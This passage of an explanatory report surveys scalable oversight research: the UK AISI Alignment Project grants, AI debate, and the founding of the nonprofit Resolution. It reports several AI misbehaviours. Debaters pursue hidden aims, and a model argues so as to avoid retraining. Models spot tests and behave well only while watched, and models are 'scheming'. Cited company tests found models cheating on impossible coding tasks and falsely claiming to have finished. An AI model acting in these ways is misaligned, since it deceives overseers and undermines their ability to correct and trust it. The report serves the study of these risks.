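Raising *t* from 50% to 90% cuts this from 300 to 33. However, the overseer has to commit to the stricter rule, because an overseer who would in fact accept a program with an 80% chance of being safe gives the AI no reason to be more selective.

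Debate adds a second AI that gains by exposing the unsafe programs. One question in the agenda is under what assumptions this fails when the debaters have objectives of their own. The agenda also covers the receiver's ability to retrain the sender and so change its objectives, which most economic models leave out. A model that can account for this may argue in whatever way is least likely to get its objectives changed.

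### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) sets out the procedure for applicants:

1. Applicants sent a short proposal by 10 September 2025.
2. UK AISI's "research sponsors" assessed its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and the team's ability to do the work.
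3. Each shortlisted team spent about three weeks improving its plan and budget with a sponsor.
4. A separate panel reviewed the full proposal. Sponsors could not sit on it, so that they would not be judging projects they had helped to write.
5. A selection board made the final decision.

About one in 13 applications succeeded, compared with nearly six in ten of those shortlisted. The sponsors' review therefore eliminated far more proposals than the independent panel, which saw only the shortlist. The timetable allowed only eight days between the deadline and the shortlist, which left little time to review each proposal.

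The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some of the rules probably favoured established institutions. The project normally paid grants monthly in arrears, and a lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host institution, which ruled out most doctoral students. The government welcomed people new to the subject in its call, but applicants without evidence of successful research were less likely to be approved, according to the guidance. Independent researchers could apply but usually needed a host organisation to manage the money.

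The sponsor may have been the most useful part of the offer for an economist or psychologist new to alignment. Sponsors typically continued monthly calls with a team after it received its grant.

### What the grants pay for

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received a grant to develop what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow their reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden aims. Another component tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is, to help the model separate fact from opinion. Like debate, the design has one model scrutinize another's claims. But a readable exchange helps an overseer only if it reflects the reasoning that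 produced the answer.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. Part of their project concerns "memory design", the choice of what an AI system remembers and forgets. The rewinding protocol of Guan, Kalai and colleagues, which the Alignment Project also helped fund, shows how making a model forget can help an overseer.

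Other grants address problems that oversight methods leave open:

- **Training:** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, whose results follow a known probability distribution. The UK institute's safety case needs evidence about where training ends up, and a more predictable optimiser might help to supply it.
- **Human preferences:** John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, also at Stanford, are studying what data an AI needs in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* also describes a separate project, led by Van Roy, on how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system.
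- **Awareness of tests:** Three research leaders in Tübingen are studying whether models can tell when they are being tested. A model that can might behave well only while somebody is checking. The grant pays five researchers for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

Of these seven projects, two deal directly with scalable oversight (LawZero's and the rewinding research) and two are closely related to it (the economists' work and the study of human preferences). The seven are a poor basis for estimating how many of all 60 concern scalable oversight, because UK AISI picked three of them to show the fund's range.

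The rewinding paper is the clearest published result so far. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cites a 2026 paper by Bergemann, Koh and Morris, "Mechanism design for alignment and control", whose title closely matches that of the funded project, so the two are probably connected. UK AISI announced the grants only in February 2026 and recommended that projects last six months to two years, so most results are likely still to come.

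### Company money and independence

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not "influence the existing process" of selection and would pay for more projects that had already been vetted. The timing supports this for the first round, since full proposals were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI announced its grant.

The rules gave funders more discretion than OpenAI's statement suggests. In its guidance, UK AISI told applicants that some funders might also score proposals by their own methods. It added that any limits on publication would depend on the funding source and type of project, and advised applicants to check before releasing results. This doesn't show that a company blocked a project or paper, but a grant-holder studying a backer's products would want those terms settled in advance.

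The advisory board has ties to both companies and grantees. UK AISI says the board's members will guide the fund's direction and research focus. They include Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer reported. Bengio is also an adviser, and LawZero received a grant. Schmidt Sciences, one of the fund's backers, has separately supported research by both Kolter and Bengio. The guidance included a promise to consider conflicts of interest but no explanation of how. The advisers' role in setting priorities does not mean they chose the grantees.

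Relying on companies for access to models may limit outside researchers' independence more than the grants do. OpenAI argued that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outside groups can explore theory and ideas that don't fit a company's plans. This division of labour is sensible on cost, but it means that a university may prove that a method should work and then have to rely on a company to test it. The Alignment Project's computing credits help with ordinary experiments, but they don't give researchers control over how a company trains its strongest models.

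### What other governments have done

Australia's AI Safety Institute has contributed most directly to research on debate, through its collaboration with the national science agency CSIRO on *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. The paper describes a debater's motives as

$$U = \Phi + \lambda\Psi$$

Here Φ measures success at the official task, such as winning the debate, Ψ measures success at a hidden aim, and λ is the weight the debater gives the hidden aim. The debater tries to raise Ψ while still winning often enough to satisfy the overseer. This problem is close to the question about revealing information that the Alignment Project put to economists.

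Canada has mainly contributed money. Its AI Safety Institute and CIFAR backed the fund, which Davidson (2025) advertised to researchers on CIFAR's behalf in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*. Canada's natural sciences research council also helped pay for Lechner and colleagues' work on debate.

ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research, has its own programme, Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams with expertise in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. Such a proof can replace the judge when somebody can write a complete specification, so formal verification is more an alternative to scalable oversight than a form of it. ARIA also supported some of the researchers behind the rewinding protocol and Lechner and colleagues' paper.

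The United States is not among the fund's backers, but its research agencies have paid for much university work on oversight. The National Science Foundation supported New York University's debates between people and MIT's study of weak judges, and the defence research agency DARPA helped fund the debates about COVID-19. These grants went to individual research groups, without a shared list of problems like the one UK AISI wrote.

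### Plans for a second round

When the British government announced the first 60 grants in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still gave that date in March. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". In the notice, UK AISI gave no reason but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes, without specifying whether they would cover scalable oversight. UK AISI's earlier Challenge Fund, described in its *Grants*, offered at most £200,000 per project, a fifth of the Alignment Project's usual maximum.

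## The move from the UK institute to the nonprofit Resolution

In May 2026, Geoffrey Irving announced plans to leave the UK AI Security Institute and start Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. Jacob Pfau and other colleagues from the alignment team followed, so the institute lost at least two of the four people who had written its 2025 agenda. Resolution is pursuing scalable oversight as one of several approaches and plans to have AI systems do much of the research.

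### From Sequent to Resolution

Irving's farewell post, *Reflections on AISI*, gives family reasons for moving back to California and says that Irving will continue to advise the institute. Irving left DeepMind for the institute believing that most worthwhile safety research needed a company's models and computing power, but now calls this "a bad take". Some work does need them, such as reinforcement learning at full scale, but Irving came to think that habit and groupthink had confined company researchers to a narrow set of strategies.

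The nonprofit launched in June under the name Sequent. It became Resolution two weeks later, after the founders discovered that a friend had just started a formal verification company called Sequent. Three of the seven founders came from the institute: Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts. The other four came from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work at Timaeus. Resolution's main office is in Berkeley, and it hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

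The founders initially wanted to raise $100 million to $150 million. Coefficient Giving awarded them $160 million, of which $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution says this took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The Alignment Project took about five months from its application deadline to announce its grants. The firm $108 million is three times the size of the Alignment Project's entire fund.

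### The case for theory outside the companies

Resolution starts from the possibility that companies will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a few years. Before anyone trains such a system, Resolution's founders want good reasons to expect that it will behave well. They think company research is unlikely to provide those reasons, because it mostly finds and fixes faults in existing models, and a fix can work without anyone knowing when it will stop working.

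On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving described three ways to study a system that does not exist yet. Researchers can experiment on the most advanced models available, which is mainly what companies do. They can design a small experiment that reproduces a problem they expect later. Or they can model the future system mathematically and work out what would happen. Irving thinks companies do almost none of the third because they have come to rely on experiments after decades of success with them.

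Irving's distrust of experiments comes partly from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from about 2022. Its developers trained it to answer factual questions without being racist. When they later trained it to write poetry, it still answered the questions properly but would readily write racist poems. The interviewer suggested that more capable models may carry good behaviour over to new tasks more reliably. Irving accepted that this was possible, but would not rely on it for a system that had passed human ability, where none of the existing evidence applies.

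Theory also suits an organisation that wants to automate its work. A computer can check a proof, which gives an AI doing research a clear signal of success, and models are better at tasks with such a signal. The founders plan to alternate between theory and experiment, so that each can expose false progress in the other. In their words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They hope to prove results under simplifying assumptions, then change real training to meet those assumptions more closely. They do not expect to prove that a real neural network is safe.

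They give two reasons for building one large organisation. First, companies may refuse to share their newest models with groups that have weak security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of good security over many projects. Second, researchers in different fields would talk more often. Separate groups that exchanged ideas only every six months would manage just a few exchanges before superintelligence arrived.

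Joining a company would have solved the access problem, but the founders wanted to be able to speak out. They wrote in their launch post that "We might need to yell" if they find only obstacles. Irving later told 80,000 Hours that this was badly put, because Resolution should publish obstacles all along, not save them for an emergency. Computer scientists already celebrate results about obstacles. For example, some of the best-known work on whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in the field, shows why certain kinds of proof cannot settle it.

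Resolution's independence is limited because it needs the companies' models to automate its research. A company that disliked Resolution's findings could hardly stop it from publishing them, but could deny Resolution early access to the next model.

The founders' criticism of company research is stronger than their case for theory. Experiments on today's models may well miss problems that appear only in more capable ones, but that does not mean a simplified mathematical model will catch them. Irving acknowledged that the companies might be right.

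### What scalable oversight needs from learning theory

Resolution's scalable oversight work covers debate, amplification and Scientist AI, the design that LawZero is developing. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from AI systems that handle parts of it. Resolution's other areas include game theory and "personas", groups of character traits that tend to appear together in a model. Irving's best guess is that a solution would combine scalable oversight with personas and a better understanding of how models learn.

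The two founding groups merged because of the connection between scalable oversight and learning theory. Timaeus specialises in singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. The founders hope to use it to find the points in training when a small intervention has a large effect on what a model becomes. The theory cannot show which behaviour to encourage. According to the launch post, scalable oversight is meant to do that.

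Oversight research has an equally large gap between its proofs and practical training. Proofs about debate assume that both debaters play well, and the founders write that debate is useless if training can't produce such debaters in practice. Learning theory might identify which games lead ordinary training towards honest play, but nobody has yet derived such a result for debate between language models.

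It might also help with obfuscated arguments. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a model may learn to produce evidence for a false claim without learning to produce the evidence against it. Whether this happens depends on which heuristics the model learns in training and in what order. Developers could use a theory that predicted this to identify which subjects are safe to debate.

A year after publishing prover-estimator debate, Irving said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." His statement is close to Barnes's criticism of the protocol. Irving added that amplification and Anthropic's method of training models against written principles could run into the same problem once people can no longer supervise the answers.

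Current models may be too weak to settle the matter by experiment. According to Irving, their accuracy drops sharply after a couple of rounds of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours. This is a reason to study long debates theoretically first. But any theory will go largely untested until models improve, which may leave little time to act on the results.

Jeremy Gillen brought a team to Resolution that works on agent foundations, the attempt to build a general theory of minds and goals. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence generally matters more than technical research. Gillen also worried that research on automation might speed up AI development. The team joined because its best guess was that Resolution would only make good use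 of existing abilities, but it does not want its presence taken as an endorsement of everything else there.

### How honest researchers could produce a false assurance

In the month Irving announced the move, the institute's own team, including Irving and Pfau, published the most detailed case against relying on automated research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan that uses a chain of AI systems. Each system helps people study its successor and estimate the probability that the successor is "scheming", or pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, people use the successor to help assess the next system. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the first system is not scheming, people who follow this plan could still end up deploying a dangerous one.

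Much of alignment research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which humans systematically misjudge. Nobody can safely test a very powerful model by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster. Researchers instead run honesty tests, study weaker models or examine a model's internal activity, and then have to judge how much the results reveal about the danger.

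AI systems doing this work may make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Other errors could spread, because once AI systems design their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure affects every later project that tries to improve the score.

Current systems misreport their work, especially when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People can catch many of these errors fairly easily, but the concern is about later systems whose work is harder to check.

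An assessment can go wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming starts at 50%, and *n* studies each produce a reassuring result that is three times as likely if the model is safe. Suppose also that all the studies rely on one theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, which has probability *q*, a scheming model would produce reassuring results just as often as a safe one. The odds that the model is safe are then

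$$\frac{1}{q + (1-q)\,3^{-n}}$$

If the theory is certain to be right, ten studies give odds of about 59,000 to 1. If it has a 10% chance of being wrong, they give odds of only 10 to 1, which leaves a 9% chance that the model is scheming. A thousand more studies based on the same theory would not reduce that 9%.

In practice, nobody knows *q*, and the links between studies may be much harder to see. They can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out fails at the same time. Choosing a few key studies would make the links easier to examine, but people would then have to trust whoever chose them, possibly an AI.

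Scalable oversight is one of two remedies the paper considers. The other is to train models on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, but researchers can't confirm that it has unless they can already judge the harder task. Debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows from the steps, while a safety assessment combines probabilities from overlapping studies. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem because the estimator can state that several subclaims may fail together, but someone still has to discover that they might.

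Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks with known answers, such as research completed after a model's training data ends. In one, a team tells an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them with AI help. In another, an AI condenses a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check. A separate AI then tries to predict the original conclusions from those studies, which shows how much information they retain.

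Science usually recovers from mistakes by trying again. Irving told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind's Go programs sometimes looked superhuman against copies of themselves and then lost badly to a person, and that the developers noticed and fixed the problem. A company that makes a similar mistake about alignment may not get a second attempt. If each of three superintelligent systems had an independent 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned, the chance that all three were safe would be about 51%.

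The paper may overstate the risk of false confidence. People who know that AI-written research contains errors can trust it less, so a million such papers might change their minds no more than a few thousand written by humans. The main harm would then be lost productivity. But this protects them only if they lower their trust enough, and errors shared across many papers are the hardest to allow for. A company racing to release its next model would also have a reason to trust the research too much.

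### The founders' answer

Resolution's founders accept most of this. In their launch post, they cite the paper, say they are not confident that automation will work in time, and promise to study how it could fail while trying to make it work. They plan to have people with good research judgement choose the problems, and to collect data on those choices so that models can learn from them. They also want models from different developers to check one another's work, though Goel and colleagues found that capable models from different developers increasingly make the same mistakes.

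Proof checking, their most distinctive safeguard, addresses only part of the problem. A computer can confirm that a theorem about debate follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe real debates. For example, it can't confirm that most true claims have the stable arguments that prover-estimator debate needs. The founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and defining honesty or safety is the kind of fuzzy task that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

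The same concern about correlated evidence applies to Resolution's portfolio. The founders say that any of their bets could fail and hope that one success would be enough. Five independent bets with a 10% chance each would give a 41% chance of at least one success. If all five depended on the same assumption, for instance that simple mathematical models capture how large networks learn, the chance could be close to 10%. Sharing staff and automated tools makes research faster, but also makes the bets more likely to fail together. Resolution plans to give each research director a good deal of autonomy, which should reduce this risk somewhat.

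Companies have begun with the parts of alignment that are easiest to automate. In an August 2026 study, Anthropic had AI systems look for ways to reduce faults such as deception and flattery, partly because public benchmarks can measure progress on them. It contrasted this work with "hard-to-supervise alignment tasks like scalable oversight". Automation may therefore speed up work on measurable faults well before it helps much with oversight.

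### Scarce researchers and a single funder

The founders concede that the field is short of experienced researchers and that they may worsen the shortage. Resolution pays well above the usual rates for nonprofits and universities. It did not initially plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it acknowledged in its launch post that this could reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. The agent foundations team has since said it will take interns and junior researchers later.

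The UK institute was already vulnerable to this kind of loss. Irving told 80,000 Hours that it finds talented junior staff much more easily than the senior staff needed to guide them. *Reflections on AISI* invites experienced research directors to apply for Irving's old job. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving also said that many safety researchers should leave companies for governments or nonprofits, where each extra person would make more difference. Resolution's first senior recruits, however, came from a government body and another nonprofit, so its launch initially moved expertise within the independent sector.

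Resolution's only funder for now is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Resolution expects that more money for the field may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If so, Resolution would depend on donors whose wealth grows with AI development, while it may need to argue for slowing that development. Irving has already argued for this, answering "Now" when asked when companies should slow down.

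There is no sign that a donor has influenced Resolution's research. A fall in the value of AI companies is a more ordinary danger, since it could shrink several of Resolution's likely funding sources at once. The conditional $52 million also gives Resolution a reason to hire quickly. Part of the firm grant will go to outside researchers, which returns some money to smaller groups but makes them indirectly dependent on the same funder.

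### What remains at the UK institute

The institute has new leaders but does not appear to have announced who now runs its alignment research. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI who helped set up the institute, would become its director. In June, the institute's website listed Chris Summerfield as research director and still named Irving as chief scientist.

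The UK institute also had a separate group, the Alignment Red Team, before the departures. A job advertisement on Built In, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes work on behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control, such as behaviour by AI research assistants inside leading companies. The team's staff might also review companies' assessments of that risk. The team looks for misaligned behaviour in existing models, whereas the debate research was meant to provide a way to train safer ones.

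The institute does not appear to have published new research on debate without Irving since the departures. The corrected version of prover-estimator debate came out in July 2026, but Irving is one of its authors. The institute also manages the Alignment Project's 60 grants, some of which will run into 2028. When 80,000 Hours asked what the institute should do next, Irving emphasised tests of dangerous capabilities, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, and advice to policymakers.

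The institute's budget, at least, is growing. In October, the government announced a package of AI measures, which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents as a way to support British AI firms and protect the country from threats. The package includes an extra £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about $161 million, almost exactly the size of Resolution's grant. The newspaper links the money to growing concern about cyberattacks and to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. It is unclear how much of it, if any, will fund scalable oversight research.

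A second independent body, RESI, founded by cryptographers, appeared in August 2026. Cryptographers have long studied how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful and possibly dishonest prover, the same problem that debate tries to solve. RESI's researchers also contributed to the rewinding protocol that the institute's Alignment Project helped to fund.
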